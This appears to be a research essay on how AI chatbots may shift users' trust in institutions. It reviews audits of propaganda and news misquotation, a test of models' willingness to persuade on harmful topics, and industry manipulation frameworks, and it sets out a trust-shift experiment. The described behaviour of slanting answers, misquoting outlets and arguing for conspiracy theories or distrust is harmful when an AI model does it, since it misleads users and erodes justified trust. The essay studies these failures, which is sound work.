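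Slanted answers can also appear on non-political topics. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)*, turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names, places or dates. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high these questions in English and in two written forms of Chinese. DeepSeek's answers contained more Chinese state propaganda and more hostility to the United States than o3-mini-high's, even on culture and lifestyle. An answer counted as propaganda if it showed even a faint trace of any one of five features. Both kinds of bias were most common in Simplified Chinese, the form used in mainland China, and nearly absent in English, so an American writing in English would rarely have seen them.

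### Why audits of foreign propaganda disagree

Another group of audits tests whether chatbots pass on content from foreign state media. The highest figure is from *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), which reports that 57% of chatbot answers about international conflicts cited state-aligned media. The report is from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that advocates a tougher American policy towards adversaries such as China and Russia. Two other tests from 2026 had much more reassuring results.

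*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a far larger audit of chatbots' answers about Ukraine. A computer program generated the audit's questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports.

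| Audit | Questions | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDD | About 180, on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, to three models | Links to state-aligned media | In 57% of answers |
| NPR and NewsGuard, in Huo | Based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia | Whether the answer debunked or spread the story | Chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines |
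| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, on Ukraine, to five models (nearly 90,000 answers) | Agreement with Kremlin narratives, uncorrected Kremlin views, links to Kremlin sites | Agreement in under 10% of answers |

The results differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. A chatbot can link to a Russian news agency and still say the agency's claim is false. FDD itself notes that the linked articles were often more extreme than the chatbots' answers. When the models in Greene and Shapiro's audit gave the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

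FDD also used a broad definition of state-aligned media. Its own experts classified the outlets, and their list included Al Jazeera, which the government of Qatar largely funds. Al Jazeera was the third most cited source overall, after Wikipedia and the website of the US Congress, and models cited it for 70% of the neutrally worded questions about Gaza. Many journalists would dispute listing it with Pravda, a network of sites that repackage Russian state news. Without Al Jazeera, the 57% would probably have been much lower. Even so, Pravda and the Russian agency TASS appeared for 20% of the neutral questions about Ukraine.

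The wording of the questions also raised the figure. Every question ended with an instruction to cite sources, and about two thirds were deliberately slanted to test whether the sources would change. People who ask about a war usually don't request sources or deliberately slant their questions. Greene and Shapiro found that agreement with the Kremlin was even rarer when the question was not based on a propaganda theme.

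Greene and Shapiro attribute the alarming results of earlier work mainly to its small scale. Small scale can't fully explain them, because a small test is as likely to underestimate the failure rate as to overestimate it, unless the researchers pick questions that invite bad answers. The choice of questions and the definition of failure probably matter more. But a large audit makes it easier to see how much those choices affect the result.

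A single audit of a chatbot that searches the web can become outdated within months, even if the audit was sound. In seven audits between March 2025 and February 2026, NewsGuard found that Claude cited Russian state-affiliated sources for 4% of typical questions, but a later audit found a sharp increase.

These findings concern foreign governments' claims, mostly about foreign wars, so they bear only indirectly on trust in a user's own institutions. The most likely effect is on users' ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Someone who sees China Daily cited as routinely as her national newspaper may start to regard them as equally reliable, though none of the three audits tested this. State outlets are easier for AI systems to cite because they are usually free to read, whereas many independent newspapers charge for access or block AI companies. FDD cites an industry study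 in which 71% of major news sites prevented AI systems from retrieving their articles.

### Errors that readers may blame on a news outlet

A chatbot can also damage an outlet's reputation by accidentally misquoting it. Suppose the woman with the second-homes question asks an assistant what the tax will cost her. It answers that, according to the national broadcaster, the rate will triple. The broadcaster had correctly reported that the rate would double. When her tax bill arrives, she concludes that the broadcaster exaggerated. The assistant has not criticised anyone, and she has no reason to suspect it unless she looks up the original story.

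Assistants make enough mistakes for this to be a real possibility. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, studied the problem with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages, and their journalists graded the answers.

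*AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, from AIB, a trade association for international broadcasters, reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources appeared in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

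Not all of these errors could harm an outlet. The 31% includes answers whose sources are missing, wrong or misleading, and a reader cannot blame a broadcaster that the answer does not name. The errors most likely to harm an outlet are false statements about what it reported. A toolkit from the EBU and BBC lists several kinds of error like this, including inaccurate claims about sources and mistakes about who first published a story.

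The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because assistants compete with them for audiences, but their journalists are also well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents their reporting. The figures date from 2025 and may not reflect the error rate of current models. The EBU and BBC had already found some improvement since an earlier BBC study.

In audience research that the BBC published alongside the 2025 study, people said they would hold news providers as well as AI companies responsible for such errors. People's predictions of their own reactions are weaker evidence than an experiment in which some participants read an accurate summary, others read a faulty one, and everyone then rates the outlet. But the politicians' attacks on journalists show that an accusation can lower trust in the outlet it names, and a reader who believes she has caught a broadcaster in a mistake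 may find the mistake more convincing than a politician's accusation.

This route is easier to check than a slanted description, because anyone can compare what the assistant attributed to the broadcaster with what the broadcaster published. Deciding whether a remark about the broadcaster's honesty is fair takes much more judgement.

### Willingness to argue for harmful positions

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), an automated test of whether a model will try to persuade. It needs no human participants, so researchers can test arguments that would be unethical to try on real people.

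Researchers instruct one AI model to convince a second of a particular claim or course of action. The second model plays a person who does not yet agree. The two exchange several messages, and a third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages contains an attempt to persuade. The topics range from harmless facts and opinions to political controversies, conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. A model's score is the share of cases in which it tries to persuade, and researchers can calculate this separately for each kind of topic and each stage of the conversation.

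The score measures a model's willingness to persuade, regardless of its skill or whether the simulated listener changes its mind. Any argument for a conspiracy theory counts as an attempt, however clumsy, but a refusal or a balanced answer does not. A model that mostly declines, as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories, would therefore score low on that topic. Kowal and colleagues found that many leading models of the time often tried to persuade on harmful topics.

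Researchers could add claims about institutions to APE, such as that the national broadcaster invents its stories or that the election authority falsifies results. The results would show which models agree to argue against a named institution, which is useful to know when studying influence operations. But because APE tells the model to persuade, it can't show what happens in ordinary use. Measuring that requires a propensity test with questions as close as possible to those of real users, because models may behave differently if they suspect they are being tested.

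## Arguments for and against measuring trust separately

AI companies assess the risk of manipulation under European rules and their own safety frameworks. None of the definitions they use mentions trust in institutions, so a company could follow all of them without asking anyone about it. Whether that should change depends mostly on how much information a trust score would add to the issue scores researchers already collect, and on who would use it.

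### What the current frameworks cover

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. Independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories. The text dates from July 2025 and was still current in September 2026.

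The code's safety chapter applies only to companies with the most advanced models. It singles out four risks for them to examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations" or important decision-makers. It adds that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights".

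This definition covers beliefs, so a company could test whether its model persuades people that a national broadcaster lies. But it isn't required to, because companies write their own risk scenarios. The word "strategic" also suggests a plan, so a model that disparages a broadcaster by default, or misquotes it by mistake, would probably fall outside the definition. However, the code lists a tendency to produce misinformation or obscure sources as a possible origin of risk, which gives companies some reason to examine what models do unprompted.

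The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (2025) calls the code's wording "too vague" and asks for a separate category covering elections, civic participation and "public trust". The complaint is slightly overstated. The organisation writes that the code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation, but the code also lists democratic processes among its examples of broader risks. The proposal is vague too, since it does not specify which institutions people should trust or what to do when they have good reason not to.

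Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe, large-scale harm more likely. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects to revise it. For some other risks, it also tracks a lower level at which harm would be significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, so a modest fall in trust among many users would probably not reach the threshold.

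OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. It used to track persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when it dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations. These measures could limit misuse, but they would not measure how a conversation changes a user's beliefs.

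OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual loss of trust would probably fail the last test because it would take months and might be reversible. It also might not count as new, since partisan websites lowered trust without AI. OpenAI also lists risks that need more research before they can meet these criteria, but persuasion is on neither list. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the omission and argued that other companies' frameworks should also cover persuasion.

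A RAND Europe researcher suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. However, OpenAI committed to assessing harmful manipulation when it signed the European code.

OpenAI may change its framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August 2026, but both of the events that prompted it involved hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

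Most of this work treats manipulation as something a person does with a model. Google DeepMind classes it as misuse, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it under malicious use. But a model can give slanted default answers or misquote news reports without a malicious user, so a company could examine every case of misuse and still miss these problems.

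### What an issue score can miss

The simplest argument for measuring trust separately is that it can change independently of people's positions on issues, as the homepage experiment suggested. Researchers who ask only about policies can therefore miss a fall in trust.

Trust also affects how people respond to later information on other subjects. Suppose the woman who asked about the second-homes tax thinks there is a 10% chance that a river will flood her street, and the national broadcaster then warns that it will. She believes the broadcaster warns of 90% of real floods and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when no flood is coming. By Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence, the warning should raise her estimate to 67%.

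Suppose a chatbot has convinced her that the broadcaster exaggerates, so she puts the false-alarm rate at 30%. The same warning then raises her estimate to only 25%, and she may decide to stay at home. Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate she assumes, from 5% to 7%, would lower her estimate from 67% to 59%. The chatbot never mentioned floods, and its remarks could also make her doubt the broadcaster's reports about a vaccine or an election count.

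Some evidence suggests that people discount information in this way. ChatGPT's arguments became less persuasive when researchers warned participants that it was biased against their party. But a change in trust does not always change other political attitudes. The fraud tweets did not reduce support for democracy, and Peyton's large increases in trust in government barely changed support for redistribution. A change in trust is therefore more likely to affect people's beliefs about events than their policy preferences.

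Measuring trust separately matters for Google DeepMind's threshold. The company cites "the viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse as one reason for not recommending costlier security for models that reach the threshold. It doesn't list these defences, but they presumably include news reports and official warnings that people believe. A model that made people distrust those sources would weaken the defences, even if it changed nobody's mind about a policy.

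Some influence operations may also aim to create distrust. The European Partnership for Democracy gives the example of forged election records that imitate official data, which could discredit a result regardless of who won. An operation could also tell left-wing users that the national broadcaster protects the rich and right-wing users that it protects the government. Suppose the left-wing users move 5 points towards the second-homes tax, the right-wing users move 5 points away from it, and both groups trust the broadcaster 4 points less. If the groups are the same size, the average position on the tax stays the same, but average trust falls by 4 points.

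The people behind influence operations rarely publish their goals, so it is hard to know how many operations aim to lower trust. RT, at least, paid only modest attention to American domestic politics. This argument therefore mainly supports measuring trust in capability tests, where researchers can instruct the model to create distrust and see how well it succeeds.

### Whether trust is too stable to measure

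Sceptics can point out that most people's political trust hardly changes over many years. Eight weeks of covert persuasion also had almost no effect on attitudes to universal basic income. If chatbots can't shift trust either, asking about it separately would waste participants' time.

But trust can be stable over the years and still respond to particular messages. The fraud tweets and the partisan homepages both lowered trust. Stability also makes a small fall easier to detect, because people's answers rarely change without a reason.

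The sceptics are right that a fall in trust measured straight after a conversation may not last. Researchers should ask the same people again a few weeks later before treating the fall as a serious risk. It would be reassuring if trust had returned to its earlier level, but researchers can only find that out if they measure trust in the first place.

### Whether a trust score would repeat the issue score

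Another objection is that a model that is good at changing people's minds about policies may be equally good at changing their trust. A separate trust score would then add no information to the issue score.

Researchers can calculate how much a separate trust score would add by testing many models and recording the average issue shift and average trust shift for each. The correlation between the two shifts, r, describes how closely they follow a straight line. If r is 1 or −1, the issue shift predicts the trust shift exactly, and if r is 0, a straight-line prediction is useless.

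With a correlation of r, the best straight-line prediction explains r² of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in trust shifts between models. At r = 0.9, it explains 81% of the variance and leaves 19% unexplained.

The 19% of variance left unexplained at r = 0.9 makes the prediction look better than it is, because variance is measured in squared units. The typical error is √(1 − r²) times the SD of the trust shifts, or 44% of the SD at r = 0.9.

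| Correlation r | Variation left unexplained | Typical prediction error, as a share of the SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 14% |

Suppose the models lower trust by 3 points on average, with an SD of 2 points between models. At r = 0.9, if a model's issue score predicts a 3-point fall, the real fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7 points. The issue score would be good enough to rank the models roughly, but not to estimate any one model's effect on trust accurately.

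Random noise supports the sceptics' case because it can make the two scores look less closely related than they are. Both scores come from samples of people, so they would vary slightly with new participants. If 80% of the variation in each score reflected real differences between models and the rest were independent noise, the measured r would be only 0.8 even if the real shifts were perfectly correlated. The formula would then give 36% of the variation as unexplained, although a trust score would add no real information. Researchers can estimate the noise by testing each model on two separate groups of people.

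They also need many models. If a study of 19 models, the number Hackenburg and colleagues tested, found a correlation of r = 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.96. The unexplained share of the variance could be anywhere from 8% to 43%. With only six models, the interval would run from 0.33 to 0.99, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

None of the persuasion studies described above reports r among its main results, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The homepage and redistribution experiments suggest that r could be low, but they did not compare AI models. In the Google DeepMind study, casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more opinion change. A model that often did this might score high on both measures, which would raise r.

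Even if r turned out to be high, researchers would first have to measure trust to calculate it. The relationship might also not hold for later models, such as one that learned during training to persuade people by disparaging the press. An r calculated from capability tests might not apply to ordinary use either. A chatbot that hasn't been told to argue for a policy may barely change anyone's position on an issue but still misquote the broadcaster every week.

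### More outcomes and more false alarms

Measuring trust separately gives researchers more chances to find an effect that isn't there. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each test of a harmless chatbot has a one in twenty chance of producing a false alarm. If researchers measure one issue stance and trust in five institutions, and the six results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Five trust questions for each of 19 harmless models would produce about five false alarms on average. Some company would then have to respond to a false finding that its chatbot lowers trust in the courts.

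Researchers can largely avoid this by choosing one main trust outcome before collecting data. That outcome can combine several questions, like the election confidence score that Berlinski and colleagues used. Researchers can then test the two main outcomes, one for the issue and one for trust, at 2.5% each, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, they would need about 21% more participants. A study of 3,000 people would need about 630 more, which adds real expense but is a weak reason to leave trust out.

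### Whom a trust score would protect

A government facing a corruption inquiry would welcome a rule that penalised chatbots for lowering trust in government, because a company could improve its score by training its model to play down the inquiry. The model's answers would then resemble the flattering local-language answers that Waight and colleagues found for countries without a free press. If a chatbot told New Yorkers that the city's own chatbot, MyCity, had given illegal advice, the score would also count their well-founded loss of trust as a harm.

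Supporters of a trust measure can reply that measuring a fall in trust does not mean calling it harmful. Researchers can report the change alongside evidence about whether the chatbot's statements were accurate and whether people became better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. They can also report rises in trust, which would make a chatbot that praised a failing public service as easy to detect as one that attacked a good one. This would help to expose a model trained to flatter a government.

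This reply is sound as research design, but it gives too little weight to how people use published numbers. Journalists will rank the models, and companies will want to avoid last place, however carefully the researchers explain that a fall in trust can be justified. The danger is greatest if a company's permission to release a model depends on the number, because the easiest way to pass would be to avoid criticising any institution.

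It also matters who sets the limit. Under the European code, companies define their own levels of acceptable risk. ALLAI, which took part in drafting the code's safety chapter, objects in its analysis *GPAI Code of Practice* that commercial actors should not make such decisions. For most risks, a public authority is the obvious alternative, but if it set the limit for trust in government, it would be deciding how much criticism of the state a chatbot may produce.

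Independent researchers who publish their results without a pass mark would avoid both conflicts of interest. The code already calls for independent outside evaluations of the most advanced models. But ALLAI points out that a company can skip them by declaring that its model is as safe as one already on the market or that no suitable evaluator was available.

### Three options

Researchers and companies could report trust as a separate headline score, add a few trust questions to studies they are already running, or not measure trust at all.

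| Option | What it would provide | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate headline score | A figure for comparing models | Pressure on companies to train models that avoid deserved criticism |
| Secondary question in existing studies | First estimates of trust shifts and of r, at low cost | Many topics give a model little reason to mention an institution |
| No measure | Shorter surveys and fewer false alarms | Readers may mistake an unchanged issue stance for no effect at all |

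A headline score for trust is premature because nobody knows how large a typical shift in trust is, how long it lasts or how closely it follows the shift in opinion on the issue. Without that knowledge, readers could not tell whether a fall of 2 points was alarming or ordinary. Leaving trust out makes sense for studies as small as the one on attacks against the Flemish broadcaster, which could easily miss a shift of the expected size.

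For large studies, a secondary question is the best choice at present, because the participants are already recruited and the surveys have room for it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes four stages in the study by Akbulut and colleagues: a measurement of each person's attitude before the conversation, another afterwards, a test of behaviour and a final survey. The researchers could have asked about trust in the news media at the first and last stages.

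The choice of topic matters more than the number of questions. In a conversation about the minimum wage, a model may never mention a court or a newspaper, so unchanged trust would be little evidence of what happens when a chatbot criticises one. Public funding for NPR and PBS, one of the topics in the Google DeepMind study, leads naturally to whether these broadcasters deserve their audience's trust. The conduct of an election would be a similarly suitable topic.

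Researchers should also commit in advance to publishing results for each institution separately, because a combined analysis like that of Luettgau and colleagues can hide a fall in trust.

If several such studies covered 20 or more models and found r well below 0.9 after allowing for noise, and if the trust shifts lasted for weeks, a headline trust score in research reports would be justified, though it should not decide whether a company can release a model. If r were above 0.95, researchers could go back to measuring only issue stances in capability tests and ask about trust occasionally, to check that the relationship still held for newer models.

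## How a test of trust shifts would be designed and scored

Nobody seems to have published a standard test of trust shifts, but researchers could build one from methods that political scientists and psychologists already use. They would randomly assign people to different conversations with a chatbot, ask how much they trust several named institutions before and after, and ask again some weeks later. Choosing the comparisons is the difficult part, because trust in a broadcaster can fall for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot said about it, and because some falls are justified.

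### Choosing institutions and questions

The test needs to measure trust in at least three institutions: one in the participant's own country that the chatbot criticises, a comparable foreign one that it mentions without criticising, and another in the participant's country that it never mentions. In the second-homes tax example, these could be the national broadcaster, a public broadcaster in a neighbouring country with a similar tax, and the courts. If trust fell only in the national broadcaster, the criticism had a narrow effect. If trust in the foreign broadcaster also fell, people may have become suspicious of broadcasters in general. A fall in trust in the courts would mean the suspicion had spread beyond the media.

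The test should use a foreign institution that people initially trust about as much as their own. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) cites parallel surveys in China and the United States about the global governance of AI, in which people trusted their own government most and their country's rival least. An American who rates Chinese state television at 5 out of 100 can hardly rate it lower. If she became suspicious of all broadcasters, only her rating of the American one would fall noticeably, and the effect would wrongly look specific to her own country.

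A question about trust in "the news media" would be hard to interpret. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people associated media trust with several things, including bias, professionalism and independence. Researchers should therefore name the broadcaster and ask separately about its accuracy and honesty.

The answer scale should be the same in every country. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged whether news items were true. The gap between ratings of true and false news was 1.28 SD in studies with a four-point scale and about 0.9 SD in those with yes-or-no answers. These studies also differed in other ways, but if researchers used different scales in two countries, they could not tell whether a difference in results came from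 the scale.

Even with the same scale and a careful translation, a rating of 60 may not mean the same thing in Denmark and Vietnam. Changes in ratings are safer to compare than the ratings themselves, because someone who tends to give high ratings will probably do so both before and after the persuasion attempt.

Researchers need trust ratings from before the conversation, but asking for them can affect the result. Blackwell and colleagues note that earlier questions can make people see an experiment as more political, and that some studies found such effects lasting for weeks. A participant who has just rated the broadcaster may pay unusual attention when the chatbot mentions it. Asking for the ratings a few days before the conversation, among questions on other subjects, should reduce this problem.

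Asking people during the conversation has a similar drawback. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their view after every message from an AI. They warn that the repeated questions may themselves change people's behaviour or encourage them to stick to their earlier answers.

### Four conversations

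The researchers would randomly assign each participant to one of four groups.

| Group | Instruction to the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Distrust | Argue against the second-homes tax, and argue that the national broadcaster reports on it dishonestly |
| Trust | Argue against the tax, and argue that the national broadcaster reports on it honestly |
| Issue only | Argue against the tax without naming any institution |
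| Unrelated | Chat about a harmless subject such as recipes |

In the distrust and trust groups, the chatbot would also mention the foreign broadcaster's coverage without judging it. Conversations should be about equally long in all four groups. The unrelated conversation only has to be dull enough not to affect trust. For example, Velez and colleagues had participants discuss their impressions of autumn, and Moore and colleagues used questions such as whether dogs are better than cats.

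Comparing the distrust group with the unrelated group gives the total effect of the conversation. Comparing the distrust group with the issue-only group isolates the effect of the remarks about the broadcaster, because both groups hear the case against the tax. The trust group shows whether the chatbot can also raise trust in the broadcaster.

The chatbot should make about as many remarks about the broadcaster in the trust group as in the distrust group. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a difference in the number of remarks for a difference in how persuasive they are. Velez and colleagues had trouble keeping these numbers equal when their chatbot argued covertly about universal basic income (UBI). Under their first instructions, the chatbot raised UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when told to argue for it and in 2 of 40 when told to argue against it. They revised the instructions until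 the shares were 30% and 23%, but the gap was wider in real use. Over eight weeks, participants averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning UBI if the chatbot supported it and 1.8 if it opposed it.

Random assignment makes groups similar on average, and blocking makes them more similar by sorting people with similar characteristics into small sets, then randomly assigning the members of each set. Velez and colleagues used sets of 20 people matched on their earlier views of universal basic income, their use of the chatbot and their trust in it. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes a chatbot experiment that blocked on party and trust in AI. A test of trust shifts should also block on initial trust in the broadcaster.

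### Calculating the shift

Using each group's average ratings, the trust shift is:

trust shift = (after − before, treatment) − (after − before, control)

For example, if trust in the national broadcaster falls by 6 points in the distrust group and by 1 point in the unrelated group, the shift is −5 points.

The own-minus-foreign contrast measures how specific the loss is to the participant's own country:

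own-minus-foreign contrast = trust shift (own broadcaster) − trust shift (foreign broadcaster)

If trust in the participant's own broadcaster shifts by −5 points and trust in the foreign broadcaster shifts by −1, the contrast is −5 − (−1) = −4 points, so most of the loss is specific to the participant's own broadcaster. If the conversation instead raised trust in the foreign broadcaster by 2 points, as a foreign influence operation might want, the contrast would be −7. If both shifts were −5, the contrast would be zero even though trust had fallen substantially, so researchers should always publish both shifts alongside the contrast.

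The spillover ratio compares the institution that the chatbot never mentioned with the one it criticised:

spillover ratio = trust shift (courts) ÷ trust shift (national broadcaster)

If trust in the broadcaster shifts by −5 points and trust in the courts by −1 point, the ratio is −1 ÷ −5 = 0.2, so the courts lost a fifth as much trust as the broadcaster. The ratio is meaningless when the broadcaster's shift is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny, uncertain number can give almost any result.

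### Why adjusting for issue stance biases the result

If people in the distrust group end up both more opposed to the tax and less trusting of the broadcaster, researchers may want to know how much trust would have fallen if nobody's view of the tax had changed. They can't find this out by comparing people in the two groups who have the same view of the tax after the conversation, because the conversation affected who holds each view.

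Suppose that half the people in each group generally trust authority and rate the broadcaster at 60, and the other half are suspicious of authority and rate it at 40. The conversation turns people against the tax but does not change anyone's trust. Afterwards, 20% of the trusting people and 60% of the suspicious people in the control group oppose the tax, compared with 60% and 90% in the treatment group.

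| Average trust in the broadcaster | Control | Treatment | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents of the tax | 45 | 48 | +3 |
| Supporters of the tax | 53.3 | 56 | +2.7 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |

When opponents and supporters are analyzed separately, the conversation seems to have raised trust in both groups, although it changed no one's trust. It turned many trusting people into opponents, so trusting people make up 40% of opponents in the treatment group but only 25% in the control group. If the conversation had lowered everyone's trust by 3 points, this analysis would have hidden almost all of the loss.

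Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, give a general formula for the error. In a simple case like this one, it becomes:

measured difference = true effect + γ × (difference in the hidden trait)

Here, the hidden trait is general trust in authority, and its effect on the rating, γ (gamma), is 20 points. Among opponents of the tax, the share of trusting people differs by 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the error is 20 × 0.15 = 3 points. In a real study, researchers may not know what the hidden trait is, and the error can have any size and direction. Adjusting for the later issue stance in a regression has the same flaw.

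Political science experiments often make the mistake of adjusting for, or selecting people by, something the treatment could have affected. Montgomery and colleagues found this in 35 of 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014. Adjusting for the view of the tax that people held before the conversation is harmless, because the conversation cannot have changed it.

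Researchers avoid the problem by assigning people to the issue-only group at random. If trust falls 5 points in the distrust group and 1 point in the issue-only group, both measured against the unrelated group, the remarks about the broadcaster account for 4 of the 5 points lost.

Researchers should also keep conversations in the analysis when the model refused its instructions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with four newer models to *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a later version of their study of conspiracy theories. One of the models, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote a theory or argued against it. A model may refuse some users more often than others, so dropping the refusals could leave an unrepresentative treatment group.

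The main result should therefore include all participants in their assigned groups, with the refusal rate reported separately. To estimate what happens when the model cooperates, researchers can use a method from Costello and colleagues' earlier experiments. For each conversation, the team checked whether the model would have complied with the opposite instruction, which let them compare only conversations in which it would have argued either side.

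### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

In this formula, d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one.

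A sensible target is to detect an effect of 0.05 SD. If one conversation lowers trust by about 0.15 SD, and 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the British study of policy opinions, the remaining effect would be 0.06 SD. Detecting 0.05 SD without adjusting for participants' earlier answers takes 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025, or about 6,270 people per group. If the analysis adjusts for earlier answers and they correlate at 0.8 with later ones, that number is multiplied by 1 − r², or 0.36, which reduces it to about 2,260.

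| Smallest effect to detect | No earlier answers | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 6,270 | 2,260 | 1,190 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 560 | 300 |
| 0.15 SD | 700 | 250 | 130 |

These savings apply when researchers use regression to adjust for the earlier answers. If they instead subtract each person's earlier answer from the later one, they need about 2,510 people per group at r = 0.8. When r is below 0.5, subtracting is worse than ignoring the earlier answers.

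The UBI experiment suggests that such precision is realistic. Velez and colleagues compared two groups with a combined 2,566 people. Without earlier answers, the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, would have been about 0.04 SD. Using six earlier measurements of each person's view reduced the standard error to 0.018 SD, which implies a correlation of nearly 0.9. With an average of fewer than 1,300 people per group, the experiment could therefore detect an effect of 0.05 SD with 80% power. The estimate for trust in the chatbot was less precise, so researchers should not assume that trust questions will allow the same precision.

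Some participants will also drop out. In the UBI experiment, 81% of each group completed the final survey. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 2,790 people per group, or more than 11,000 in total, to end up with 2,260 in each of the four groups. The similar dropout rates were reassuring. If people whom the chatbot had made angry at the broadcaster were more likely to leave, researchers would underestimate the chatbot's effect.

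The additional measures can need even larger samples. The own-minus-foreign contrast needs up to twice as many people if there is no correlation between the parts of the two ratings that earlier answers don't predict. The spillover ratio is even less precise. With 2,260 people per group, r = 0.8, an SD of 25 points and independent errors, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 0.2 would run from about 0.02 to 0.38. This would show that some trust in the courts was lost, but not whether the spillover was trivial or substantial.

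### Later answers and real choices

The follow-up survey can be short. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the researchers repeated only their main questions at least a month later. Researchers should commit to the follow-up before they see the first results. If they follow up only when the immediate effects are large, they can't learn whether small effects fade or grow. Velez and colleagues, for example, cancelled their follow-up after finding no large immediate effects.

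Answers given a month apart will probably correlate less strongly than answers given a few days apart. If the correlation over a month is 0.7, detecting a remaining effect of 0.06 SD would require about 2,220 people per group at the follow-up.

Researchers should also check whether people act on their lower trust. They could offer participants several outlets' reports on an unrelated news event, such as a flood. Each participant would choose one report to read and then answer a factual question about the flood, with a small payment for a correct answer. Someone who says the broadcaster lies but doesn't believe it might still choose its report when money depends on accuracy.

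The fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues shows why ratings cannot replace a measure of behaviour. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory and said how likely they would be to share it. With three of the four models, arguments for and against the theories changed beliefs by broadly similar amounts. But arguments against a theory lowered the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by only 4 to 9 points.

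Costello and colleagues used mock posts because getting people to spread conspiracy theories would have been unethical. Having people choose a news report doesn't raise that problem, so researchers can observe a real choice. With 2,260 people per group, a test could detect a difference of about 4 percentage points in how often people choose the broadcaster.

### Scoring justified distrust

Researchers need ratings of both reliable and unreliable sources to tell whether a fall in trust is justified. Song and colleagues wanted to know what makes people believe false stories, so they showed 1,601 people in Spain and Britain only articles based on such stories. With that design, a low rating could mean good judgement or a general suspicion of news.

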